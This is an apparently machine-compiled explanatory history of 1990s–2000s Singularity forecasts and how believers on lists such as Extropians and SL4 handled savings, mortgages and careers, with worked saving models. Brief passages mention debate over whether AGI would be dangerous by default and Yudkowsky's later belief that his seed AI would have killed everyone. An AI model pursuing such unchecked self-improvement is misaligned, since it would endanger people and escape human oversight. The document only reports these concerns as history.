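# Life decisions made on Singularity predictions in the 1990s and 2000s, and how they turned out

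## What was the Singularity, and when did people expect it?

The Singularity is the predicted point when people or their machines create an intelligence greater than human, after which human affairs become hard to foresee. The idea took shape in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly in the United States, among science-fiction writers, programmers and transhumanists (people who think technology should be used to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human ability). Many expected to live to see it. A few thought it might come within a decade or so, and some people chose careers, handled money or thought about families with that in mind.

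### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, had talked about the Singularity since the 1980s, and he wrote a paper on it for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) describes four ways greater-than-human intelligence could arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network and its users might "wake up", interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge extended that trend and predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge also gave specific dates, saying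 he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge based his case for an abrupt change on a comparison with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but humans can imagine the results of different actions and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a similar speedup, and that they could design still more intelligent machines in even less time. This last idea came from the statistician I. J. Good, who called the process an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s and thought the first such machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. Vinge added that nobody can see past the event. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University keeps in a collection of early internet predictions, he said this was why he chose the word "singularity".

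Vinge was less certain than his dates suggest. He described an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware as powerful as a brain was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people believed, in which case existing hardware might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever become self-aware. He also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only well after hardware had become more powerful than the brain.

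Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who later became the idea's best-known promoter, used the word more loosely. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) gives his definition: "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that it transforms human life irreversibly. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential, and thought fast progress without it would only bring "a glut of technical riches". The difference affects how to read their forecasts, because Vinge thought it a small leap from a machine as smart as a human to the end of the human era, while Kurzweil put about sixteen years between the two.

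### Self-improving AI, nanotechnology and ordinary plans

Vinge's four routes shrank, in most conversations among believers, to AI that improves itself, with molecular nanotechnology as its companion or rival.

*Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, a November 1996 letter by a member of a transhumanist email list, sets out the case for self-improving AI. It starts from the premise that computers double in power every eighteen months. Once computers do the research themselves, each doubling takes eighteen months of their thinking time, so a machine that thinks twice as fast finishes in nine calendar months. The next doubling takes four and a half months, the one after that a little over two, and the infinite series (18 + 9 + 4.5 + ...) adds up to thirty-six months. On this reasoning, computers' power grows without limit within three years of their matching human researchers. The arithmetic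 is correct, but the conclusion holds only if thinking time is the only limit on how fast chips can be designed and made, and if each doubling is no harder to find than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young programmer and writer, used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to start such a process by repeatedly improving its own design until it surpassed people.

The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that would build objects atom by atom. Readers expected the technology to end material scarcity, to be a catastrophic weapon, or both. The historian Patrick McCray (2012) describes Californian enthusiasts who, from the 1970s on, responded to political talk of an "era of limits" by promoting space colonies, nanotechnology and life extension. Many believers thought that AI and nanotechnology would arrive close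 together, since a superhuman AI could design the tiny machines, and the machines could build the computers that such an AI would need.

Either technology would change what a person has to plan for. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected table-top devices of the 2020s to make almost any product from very cheap raw materials, resulting in "radical wealth creation". He also expected robots the size of blood cells to correct DNA and reverse ageing. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs until only a small elite did truly productive work, and he thought immortality would be achievable in the best case. If these predictions are right, a pension, a healthy old age and a place on a career ladder are worth less than they seem. Vinge also counted the physical extinction of the human race among the possibilities, which would make such long-term plans pointless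 too.

The argument does not cover the years of ordinary life before the Singularity, or the chance that it never comes. Anyone who acted on the forecast had to decide how much weight to give each.

### Where believers met

The main meeting place of the 1990s was the email list of the Extropians, a mostly American and largely libertarian group of transhumanists around Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to Los Angeles. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, More started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell in 1990. Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page that indexes the magazine, lists 17 issues up to 1996, with articles on digital cash, private law and "uploading" (copying a mind into a computer). Drexler, More and five others contributed to "Future Forecasts", a feature in issue 15. The institute held conferences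 from 1994 to 2005.

The group was small. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the list. The institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment, and More admitted to McClellan that it was only just getting by. Several of the people McClellan met had come to the group through cryonics, the preservation of dead people at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. It offers a second chance to anyone who dies before the technology arrives. One of them, Romana Machado, worked at Apple and looked forward to "godlike powers and a post-scarcity economy". She had also published a list of five things to do in the meantime, which included a cryonics contract and a plan for one's financial future.

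People interested mainly in nanotechnology had the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in California in 1986. The two circles overlapped. *my recollection of how this all got started*, a LessWrong memoir by someone who found the Extropians list in the late 1990s, mentions Drexler and Peterson among the big names of the time, though the writer is no longer sure who was on the list.

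In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a new mailing list for Singularitarians, people who want the Singularity to happen and work to bring it about. He repeated complaints that the Extropians said too little about what to do now, that none of the people talking had the resources to do anything, and that too many posts were poor. The new list would cover only specific efforts and immediate choices aimed at reaching the Singularity "as fast as possible". Its rules excluded philosophy, ethics and debate about whether a future is desirable in principle. Yudkowsky approved each member himself. He expected to have plenty of intelligent members but not much money, and said he would relax the standard of dedication to admit "any random millionaire" who was mildly interested.

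The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates another list, SL4, to February 2000 and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to July of that year. SL4 stands for "Shock Level 4", Yudkowsky's label for the most startling class of future technology. According to the LessWrong memoir, the main topic on the list was artificial general intelligence (AGI), and above all whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous and convinced the memoir's author. He hoped to build what he called Friendly AI, a superhuman AI whose goals are good for people. Several members then moved to *Overcoming Bias*, a blog where Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson wrote, and after that to LessWrong. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By the 2010s, many of the same people were sharing houses and parties in Berkeley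 with newcomers who had come for AI safety or for effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or work.

*Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) traces the whole line, including cryptocurrency, back to the Extropians list. It is a journalist's reconstruction, but the memoir tells much the same story from the inside. Some of the people who now worry about AI were therefore present for the forecasts of the 1990s or learned from people who were.

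### The dates

Kurzweil gave the most exact dates of the period and explained how he reached them. He estimated that 10 quadrillion calculations per second would equal all the regions of a human brain, and that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing by 2020. He also expected brain scanning to give scientists effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. From these estimates he concluded that human-level AI would arrive by the end of the decade. He predicted that machine intelligence would then keep doubling its capability each year, and that the intelligence created in 2045 alone would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Kurzweil had already made a public bet on the date for human-level AI. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, in which Kurzweil bet that a machine would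 pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge has to tell a computer from a person by conversation. The publisher of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* traces the 2029 date to his books of 1999 and 2005.

Moravec also based his forecast on hardware. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he noted that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years. He expected hardware to match human intelligence in less than fifty years, but gave no date for the software.

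Others on the list distrusted dated predictions. In December 1996 Sullivan, in *PREDICTION: Naive extrapolation*, recommended a 1961 article by a writer named Stine to members who liked to attach dates to their predictions. Stine had extrapolated the trends of his day much as they were doing. One illustration showed a couple dining in a domed colony on the Moon. Sullivan noticed that it gave no year and called that a good move. Hanson (1998), in *The Problem with Futurism*, quotes Max More complaining that a reporter had made him sound careless about the timing of life extension, although he had declined to say when a breakthrough would come.

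In October 2000, Andrew Lias wrote that the Singularity might come by 2020, in 2520, or tomorrow, and that it was foolish to insist on a date when AI researchers had so often embarrassed themselves by doing so. Leitl (2000), in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, thought this too harsh. He replied that one can surely assign probabilities, and that his own peaked slightly after 2020. He would be surprised if nothing had happened by 2050, and joked that in that case people could telephone him at the old people's home or leave a note by the dewar, the flask in which a cryonics company stores its patients.

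| Who | Year stated | What was to happen | Date or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Moravec, in *The Age of Robots* | 1993 | Hardware to match human intelligence | Before about 2043 |
| More, in Hanson | 1998 | Major breakthrough in life extension | Declined to give one |
| Lias, in Leitl | 2000 | Singularity | None: perhaps 2020, perhaps 2520 |
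| Leitl | 2000 | Singularity | Most likely just after 2020, very probably by 2050 |
| Kurzweil, in *A Wager on the Turing Test* | 2002 | A machine passes the Turing test | By 2029 |
| Kapor, in *A Wager on the Turing Test* | 2002 | The same | Not by 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | End of the 2020s |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 |

Despite the excitement around them, these dates were far off for someone planning a life. A person aged 30 in 1995 would be 64 in 2029 and 80 in 2045. Even if the Singularity came around 2017, the middle of Vinge's range, that person would have to earn a living for more than twenty years first. Only a handful of people expected a Singularity within a few years, most notably Yudkowsky, who changed his dates more than once.

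### Sudden, slow or never

Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, thought the subject had too much enthusiasm and too little argument, so he tried to organise a debate. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998) describes how he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the discussion continued for two weeks on the Extropians list.

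Hanson and More both disputed the timing. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors that do the thinking get faster. He objected that human progress had accelerated over a hundred thousand years in which brains got no faster, and that the rate of progress had hardly changed over the previous century, even though computers had become enormously faster. Finney (1998), a programmer who sided with Vinge on this point, replied that computers still supplied too little of the world's total thinking power for the effect to show, and that this would change within a few decades if the trends held. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument and estimated that the economy would then double perhaps every two years. The world economy at the time took fifteen years or more to double, so this would be an extraordinary boom, but Hanson was not sure that it amounted to Vinge's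 Singularity.

Vinge's own contribution to the thread with Finney was milder than his essay. He claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that what followed it would be harder to understand than past advances. Asked to bet, which he called really foolish, he ranked a very fast takeoff through networks of many small computers first, and no Singularity at all second, because engineers might never learn to manage the complexity of software. Hanson gave up at this point. He complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon the Singularity would happen but would not defend them, and that Drexler had expressed equally dramatic opinions about nanotechnology in private but had not, to Hanson's knowledge, argued for them in public. If Hanson was right, the two most influential sources of early dates never exposed those dates to criticism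 that might have changed them.

Hanson also argued that public forecasts were so unreliable because visionaries overestimate change, as readers expect them to, and academics underestimate it to look sound. This left no outlet for moderate forecasts. He proposed betting markets as a remedy, but they were mostly illegal.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist trained in neuroscience, objected to the apocalyptic tone of the predictions as much as to their dates. In May 2001 another member remarked that some predictions on the list sounded like Christian sects announcing the end of the world. Sandberg agreed, and wrote that such thinking makes people ask when the Singularity will occur instead of what the options are. He expected "a swell", a broad change across society that might take quite some time. Atkins (2001), in *Re: Repent, for the End of the World is near*, accepted part of the criticism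 but thought the technology would become cheap so quickly that change would still be fast, whether a few people went first or everyone advanced together. The dispute never ended, and More, in *Extropic Thoughts*, was still publishing against a sudden Singularity in the summer of 2025.

Most of the evidence for what these people believed and did is what they wrote in public. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* presents an archive of about 256,000 messages from twenty years, though a reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post pointed out that about a year and a half is missing. A volunteer, Deku-shrub, has pieced together most of the early magazines. Memoirs and anecdotes fill some gaps, but they were usually written from memory years later, and mostly by people who stayed. The record leaves out subscribers who read but never posted and people who quietly lost interest.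 It also lacks much of what the Singularitarians told each other about their incomes, because Yudkowsky's rules forbade members to quote their mailing list outside it.

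## Did believers stop saving, or borrow as if they would never repay?

As far as anyone can tell, most believers did neither. Members of the Extropians list joked about mortgages they would never have to pay off, and a few suspected one another of neglecting their savings, but most of those who described their own finances mentioned retirement accounts and mutual funds. One person, on a later forum, admitted to saving less because of the forecast. No confirmed case has turned up of someone going broke by borrowing in expectation of a Singularity. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of email threads and web discussions in which people volunteered facts about themselves, and anyone who had made an expensive mistake had little reason to join in.

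### The mortgage question, 2001

In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a list member in his late forties, teased Yudkowsky about how his date for the Singularity kept getting earlier. It had been 2035, when Fehlinger would be 83, then 2025, and now 2008, "before I've even retired or paid off my mortgage!" Yudkowsky replied that Fehlinger should not rely on escaping the mortgage, because the range of likely dates still ran to 2020. He added that Fehlinger could safely count on a Singularity by 2025, because that year now seemed so far beyond the expected date.

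The first half of this advice was sound even for someone who never expected a Singularity, since it still involved making the mortgage payments. The second half was unsound because Fehlinger would turn 73 in 2025, and if he took Yudkowsky at his word, he had no reason to save for the years after that. A thirty-year mortgage signed that month would still have had six years to run at the start of 2025. Nothing suggests that Fehlinger acted on the remark. He had already written that he would not expect commercial products by 2008, even if a major shift in computer hardware was visible by then.

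Yudkowsky gave several reasons for predicting an earlier Singularity. He had once imagined the human race pooling its computers to build a seed AI, but now believed he could build one himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power required by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He reasoned that brain cells switch only about 200 times a second, so a brain needs huge numbers of them working in parallel to do what a fast chip does in sequence. Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected. Finally, he had stopped asking how ludicrous it was to expect a cent from Social Security, the American state pension, and started asking how soon he had to do something to get it done before the Singularity.

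That last reason isn't evidence of when the Singularity would come, but it helps explain how Yudkowsky could use two dates. Someone facing an uncertain deadline should plan to finish their project by the early end of the range but budget for living expenses until the late end. Yudkowsky was working towards 2008 and told Fehlinger to budget until 2020. His mistake was to make no allowance for the Singularity coming after 2020.

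A month later Yudkowsky joked that the first sign of the Singularity would be refinancing your house and getting a thirty-second mortgage. Jokes like this are poor evidence of how anyone borrowed. In May 2001 Curt Adams, one of the list's sceptics, asked whether any member did things that would be irrational or unusual unless a Singularity was near. His two examples were taking out a 125% mortgage, since you might never need to repay it, and refusing professional training whose main purpose was to earn more money.

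A 125% mortgage is a loan for a quarter more than the house is worth, so the buyer of a $200,000 house borrows $250,000 and has $50,000 left to spend. Taking one is a better test of belief than naming a date, because the borrower loses money if the prediction is wrong. The gamble is also less attractive than it sounds, because repayments start at once, and even someone certain that the Singularity would come in 2008 needed an income until then. If the extra $50,000 runs for thirty years at 7% interest, for example, the repayments on it are about $333 a month. If the Singularity wiped out the debt after seven years, the borrower would have repaid $28,000 and come out about $22,000 ahead. If it never came, the borrower would pay about $120,000 in all.

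François-René Rideau, a programmer who answered Adams the same day, reported no such behaviour. He did not expect a Singularity in his lifetime, except as a faint possibility some decades away, and he turned to the idea of lending money to people who expect the end of the world. The next day, in the same thread, Atkins urged members to ask what they wanted from the coming change and did not mention money. Nobody seems to have answered yes to Adams. This is only weak evidence that nobody could truthfully have said yes, because a member with a 125% mortgage would have been admitting it to a sceptic.

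### Who was saving in 2002?

The fullest discussion of members' money began with an accusation from Robert Bradbury, who worked on the biology of ageing. He said extropians should have been the first to invest for lives lasting centuries, but he saw no evidence that any he knew had done so. Bradbury had read about the discovery of a gene linked to long life, and in *AGING* (Bradbury 2002) he predicted that treatments based on it could raise average lifespan from about 75 to about 90 within the decade. He argued that people who expect to live for centuries need no financial skill. They need only put $100 to $1,000 into a savings account or mutual fund and leave it alone until its yearly growth covers their living costs. (At a steady 7% a year, $1,000 would take about ninety years to reach the point where it yields $30,000 a year, ignoring inflation.)

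Bradbury suggested four explanations. Members might not really believe in life extension. They might expect "NanoSantas", meaning nanotechnology that provides goods for free, or a "SysOp", a superhuman AI that looks after everyone. Or they might think the Singularity would disrupt things so thoroughly that no plan for getting rich made sense. The last three all amount to waiting for rescue, which Bradbury considered risky. Ordinary medical progress might keep a person alive and well for another thirty to fifty years without any of these other changes happening, leaving them too poor to live independently.

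Members objected within hours. One of them, More, asked whether Bradbury had surveyed anyone, and suggested that he had seen no evidence because he had not asked for any. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, made the same complaint and said he was a saver himself, though he wondered whether land might be safer than a bank account over the very long run. The next day Bradbury conceded that he had done no survey and might be drawing conclusions without many facts, but he kept his suspicion. He also acknowledged that if the Singularity would arrive within 15 to 30 years, "investing of any type at all may be rather foolish", although it made good sense for anyone who liked to be prepared.

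More had proposed a poll of members' investing habits, and Bradbury promised to think about the wording, but there is no sign that the poll took place. It was the best chance to learn how believers as a group handled their money, and only individual reports remain.

Most of those reports describe people saving. Williams (2002), in *Finnancial Planning*, described putting 10% of his pay before tax into a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, and never withdrawing any of it. He set aside another 10% for emergencies before spending on anything else, and kept three months' worth of it easily accessible. Finney had money in both savings accounts and mutual funds. By his own account, More had been a net saver for five or six years and had at one time saved half his income, but he had lost much of those savings when technology shares fell.

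Some members saw radical technology as a reason to save. Duane Hewitt, an industry scientist, expected life-extension treatments to be expensive at first and possibly illegal, so he wanted as much capital as he could get. He had paid into a 401(k), moved the money to a personal retirement account when he changed jobs, and claimed returns of 25 to 30% a year since 1997. He dismissed NanoSantas and SysOps as miracles outside anyone's control, and thought a new Dark Age was more likely than a Singularity. A 2004 message, *how much to save for a future containin anti-aging medicine?*, reasoned similarly, using the $100,000 to $200,000 cost of a major medical procedure at the time as a guide and warning readers not to expect insurers or governments to pay.

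List members had also encouraged investing for years. In May 1997 one proposed an Extropian investment club, and More suggested recruiting for it at a panel called "Investing in the Future" at the group's next conference. *I want more of you to get rich/er* (Bokov, 2000) linked to free investment guides. During the 2002 thread More told the younger members to put at least 10% of each pay packet into a separate account immediately and to live as though the rest were their whole income. A young reader of the list in those years would have seen far more encouragement to save than to stop saving, though it is not known how many subscribers followed the advice.

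Bradbury's suspicion had some support. Barbara Lamar, a lawyer in Texas, said she had sensed the NanoSanta attitude among some of the younger members. Finney thought some people, mostly young, might be counting on rescue, and hoped they had a contingency plan. Lamar herself believed to some extent that the Singularity would make plans for building wealth irrelevant, but she saw such an uncertain future as a reason to save, because money set aside would help her stay flexible.

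Even if many members had saved little, their forecasts may not have been the cause. Lamar quoted figures showing that Americans as a whole saved only 0.4% of their after-tax income in September 2000, so an Extropian who saved little might have been a typical American. Another member, who signed himself Reason, pointed out that many people in the group were starting ventures, which strains anyone's finances in the short term. More had once run up $30,000 of credit card debt, but he blamed his years as a graduate student and a visa that for a while let him work only for the Extropy Institute, at a very low salary. Those causes have more to do with his devotion to the movement, or with immigration law, than with a belief that debts would vanish.

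A 25-year-old programmer who believed in the Singularity could also have had a conventional reason for saving little, namely expecting to earn more later. Finney's pay had grown sevenfold in 23 years, or nearly 9% a year. Money put into a savings account at the start of his career had grown more slowly, so he thought saving it would have left him worse off. Although More thought the habit of saving was worth having, he agreed that saving heavily in the early, low-paid years might not be the best plan.

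Yudkowsky objected to how Bradbury had framed the choice. He thought people could also spend money on bringing the Singularity sooner, rather than just wait for it with or without savings. A believer who gave heavily to that cause could end up with as little in the bank as one who saved nothing while waiting for NanoSantas.

### Dan Fabulich's savings goal

Two months later Fabulich (2002), a 22-year-old who was about to start saving, asked the list in *Immortality and Personal Finance* how to choose between these uses. He had read in personal finance books that he should begin by setting goals. For retirement this meant deciding how much income he would need, how much risk he could accept and how long he was willing to work. He could not set these goals because he did not know whether he would retire and die in the ordinary way or whether his money might help scientists to defeat death first.

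Fabulich worked out the two extreme cases. If he could be sure that working as hard as possible would make him immortal, and that he would miss out otherwise, he would work that hard, take as little leisure as he could, and leave all his rest for afterwards. Economists call this a corner solution, where the best plan is to do as much as possible of one thing and as little as possible of another, rather than to compromise between them. If he could be sure that he would die whatever he did, he would invest and retire as the books recommended.

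Asked how likely immortality was in his lifetime, Fabulich thought the most sober answer was "I have no idea". It was even harder to judge how much his own contribution could change the odds. He had modest tastes and would not normally need to work very hard, so if he chose the corner and was wrong, he would have a less happy life and fail at its main purpose, but if he was wrong to choose the ordinary plan, he would die. The answer also affected his career, because giving billions would require a better-paid and duller job, while he could design computer games or do metaphysics if he only had to survive until 2067.

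Those who replied to Fabulich encouraged ordinary prudence. Mike Linksvayer told him that his contribution probably did not matter, because money was only one bottleneck and he would need to become very rich to make a difference. Linksvayer also mentioned that he was 32 and currently "un-saving". He is the only person in these threads who said he was running down his savings, but he gave no reason, and nothing connects it to the Singularity. Williams advised building a substantial nest egg first and giving some of it away later; in the meantime, Fabulich could afford to join an organisation such as the Extropy Institute. Another member suggested looking for plans that worked reasonably well in every future Fabulich considered likely.

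Bradbury recommended a different kind of insurance, a cryonics plan, as the best way for Fabulich to benefit from research that he helped to pay for.

Chris Arkenberg, a 31-year-old outside the group, thought life extension largely a selfish fantasy. He had recently seen two people around 50 die of sudden illnesses. He doubted that he would live to collect his retirement savings, but he paid into two accounts anyway. Fabulich, whose father had died earlier that year, replied that he feared the opposite mistake, that someone who gave up hope might not invest time and money that could have saved his family. He found the thought of wasting his only chance haunting.

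The longest argument was with Yudkowsky (2002), who began by asking whether Fabulich was thinking of himself or of everyone. Fabulich quoted him as saying that a purely selfish person who could not influence the future should spend all his money on improving his own chance of survival. Yudkowsky argued that for an altruist it hardly mattered whether the Singularity was 95% or 5% likely, so long as one person's efforts could raise the chance by 0.001 percentage points. With six billion people alive, that increase was worth about 60,000 lives.

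This reasoning doesn't require confidence in a date, but it depends heavily on the effect of one person's effort, which nobody could measure. If that effect was zero or harmful, the multiplication gives nothing or a loss. Fabulich warned that people who wrongly believed in the Singularity would work harder than anyone else, accomplish nothing, and have less happy lives because they kept postponing happiness. Yudkowsky accepted this as a real possibility. He said he probably did give up some immediate happiness, and that he was willing to stake it because he thought the odds were good.

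Two days later Fabulich replied that his question had been precisely whether the bet was a good one. The dispute continued into May, when Yudkowsky insisted that people should not make choices by avoiding every bet that might end in frustration, and it grew to include the question of raising a family. Fabulich's messages show how a young believer reasoned about money before he had much of it, but what he eventually did with his savings is unknown.

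### "Of course not!"

*What world are you going to retire into?*, a 2007 blog post, describes the bluntest advice against saving. At a conference, the blogger and her boyfriend asked Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute whether they should be saving for retirement. Peterson looked at them as if they were insane and said, "Of course not!" She agreed that money was still good to have and that they should be saving something, but thought they would do better to spend on improving themselves. The argument was that skill, ideas and reputation would matter more than retirement savings in a world where nanotechnology had ended scarcity.

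Overall, Peterson advised saving modestly and learning a lot, not giving up saving. This is an anecdote about a conversation, told by one of the people who heard it, and it doesn't indicate what Peterson did with her own money. An anonymous commenter on the post, in a first full-time job, had been wondering whether to start saving for retirement and concluded "'guess not". By the end of the comment, the commenter was thinking of saving anyway, in the hope that the government would sort things out for people who never grew old enough to collect. There is no record of whether the commenter opened an account.

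Two years after that post, Peterson's organisation, the Foresight Institute, published a case for the opposite policy. *Early Retirement* (2009) summarised a workshop on the economics of human-level AI, where Robin Hanson and the roboticist James Albus spoke. Peterson suggested the title as a friendlier name for the Singularity. If a human-level AI cost a million dollars in 2020 and its price fell as fast as that of other computing, it might cost a thousand dollars in 2030 and one dollar in 2040, give or take a decade. No employer would then pay a human to do the same work, so people could no longer live on their wages and everybody would "need to have some capital". Anyone who expects to lose their wages within a few decades has a strong reason to save more now, unless they trust governments to share out the wealth. Albus had worked out a detailed scheme for the transition, but *Early Retirement*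 treated it as only one possibility.

Economists have disagreed in the same way about what a whole society of believers would do. At the Singularity Summit in October 2008, James Miller, an economist at Smith College, predicted that people would save less for retirement as belief in the Singularity spread, according to Wired's *Expectation of Machine Intelligence Could Change Social Behavior, Says Economist* (2008). Because less saving leaves less money to lend, he expected higher interest rates and different patterns of mortgages. He also thought believers would spend more on staying alive until the event, for example on safer cars. A later model, *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, describes people saving more beforehand because they are competing to own more when the technology arrives. Its author accepts that both effects probably operate. Miller's prediction was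 about large numbers of future believers, so it is not evidence that believers in 2008 had cut their savings.

The clearest reports of someone acting on the forecast come from LessWrong in 2010. Members were arguing about a man who had written on another site, Hacker News, that he was making no plans for retirement because he expected the Singularity first. One member called it a bad idea. Another replied that it was the wise choice given what the man believed, and that people would think him foolish mainly because he let his beliefs affect his decisions. This defender did not share the man's confidence, and suspected that he had failed to allow for errors in his own thinking. But the defender argued that an ordinary retirement plan also relies on a single assumption, that the present financial system will last for decades, and that friends, connections and useful skills had protected old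 people in every kind of society.

A third participant thought a Singularity and a major economic upheaval were each much more likely within thirty years than business as usual, and expected dollars to be worth much less to them at age 60. They still contributed to a retirement account, and had arranged only about 8% of their savings to suit either scenario. But they had stopped contributing the maximum, which had been a quarter of their pre-tax earnings, and they kept a car loan they could have paid off. They wrote that to be really consistent, they should empty most of the account and pay the penalty.

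The participant with the car loan reported reducing an unusually high rate of saving and carrying a small debt a little longer. This is self-reported conduct, and the record contains little more. The man from Hacker News had only announced an intention, and nobody in the argument knew what was in his bank account. Neither is known to have suffered as a result, and the thirty years will not be up until 2040.

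### How sure would a person have to be?

Someone who saved $3,000 at the end of each year for 25 years and earned a steady 7% would end up with about $190,000. Skipping the first five years, perhaps because a Singularity seemed likely by 2008, would reduce the total to about $123,000. The five missed payments add up to only $15,000, but missing them would leave the saver about $67,000 poorer, because the earliest payments have the longest time to grow. Skipping the last five years instead would reduce the total by about $17,000.

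A loss of that size is serious but not ruinous. A person who notices it early can make up the whole amount by paying in about $1,630 more in each of the remaining twenty years, at the same rate of return. Real markets do not return a steady 7%, as More had learned from his technology shares. This calculation also leaves out whatever enjoyment the person got from spending the $15,000.

Whether the gamble made sense depends on how likely the rescue was. A second illustration treats this as a choice between two equal periods of life. A person earns an income in the first and has only savings to live on in the second. The person saves a share *s* of the income, and *p* is the probability that savings turn out to be useless, because by then everyone is either rich or dead. Assume that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling of what a person spends adds the same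 amount of satisfaction. The saver then wants to make this as large as possible:

ln(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) ln(*s*)

The first term is the satisfaction from spending now. The second is the satisfaction from spending later, weighted by the chance that savings will matter. At the best choice, moving a little more money from one period to the other brings no gain, which means that 1/(1 − *s*) equals (1 − *p*)/*s*. Solving for *s* gives

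*s* = (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*)

A fixed rate of interest would not change the result, because it only adds a constant to the logarithm. *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simpler rule. The writer estimates the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement, and saves that percentage of the normal amount. The table applies both methods to a person who would normally save half.

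| Probability that savings become useless | Share saved with logarithmic satisfaction | Share saved under the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.5% |

The saver with logarithmic utility cuts back more slowly because the first dollars saved are worth so much in a future without rescue. Someone who gives rescue a 50% chance still saves two-thirds of the normal amount. Saving nothing, the equivalent of Fabulich's corner, is right only for someone who is certain of rescue.

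That conclusion is so strict because the saver in the model has nothing else to live on. Most people have something, such as a state pension or relatives. If a pension equal to a fifth of the person's former income is guaranteed, the formula becomes *s* = (0.8 − *p*)/(2 − *p*), and saving nothing is best once *p* reaches 0.8. So a believer with such a pension could rationally stop saving at a level of confidence that some people on the list did express. Yudkowsky thought it ludicrous to expect anything from Social Security, so he would have needed more confidence than that to justify saving nothing.

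The probability in the formula, *p*, is also lower than the probability of a Singularity, because in some Singularity futures AI takes over most work and people live on the capital they already own. Someone who is 80% sure of a Singularity before old age, but thinks money would still be useful in half of those futures, has a *p* of 0.4. Without a pension, the model's optimal saving rate for that person is about 38% of income, compared with 50% for someone who expects no Singularity.

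## What happened to Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan to build the Singularity himself?

Yudkowsky did not build the Singularity. The plan he published in January 2000 had stalled by 2003, and by then he believed it would have killed everyone if it had worked. He had advised Fehlinger to keep budgeting for a mortgage, but he staked his own career on the Singularity and explained his reasons publicly at almost every step. Nobody else of the period left such a full record of a career decision. Much of that record consists of blog posts he wrote in 2008 about events six to twelve years earlier, so messages from the time are better evidence where they exist.

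### In a hurry at 17

Yudkowsky turned 17 in September 1996. According to Wikipedia's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he taught himself and attended neither high school nor college. There is no sign that he skipped them because he expected the Singularity, so his lack of schooling can't be counted as a result of the forecast, though it left him without a degree to fall back on. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told the science journalist John Horgan that he saw no reason to doubt economists who consider college mostly a positional good, which people want because it puts them ahead of others.

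His enthusiasm for technology came from books. In *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky 2008), he recalled reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at nine. Pournelle was answering writers who predicted famine and the exhaustion of the Earth's resources, and Yudkowsky came to see scientists and engineers on one side and people who feared what they could not understand on the other. He thought anyone who said technology has risks as well as benefits seemed to want applause or regulation. He later thought this had made it hard for him to slow down, because caution felt like joining the wrong side.

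By November 1996 Yudkowsky was arguing on his web pages that people should aim to reach the Singularity as soon as possible. A reader, Tim Freeman, wrote to disagree, and Yudkowsky copied their exchange to the Extropians list (*Interim purpose*, 1996). Freeman wanted to maximise the chance of a Singularity rather than its speed. He argued that the suffering caused by a delay was small compared with what people would lose if the Singularity never came. He thought there was a good chance it would not happen by 2035, so it was prudent to be able to wait. He recommended looking after one's health and succeeding in ordinary business.

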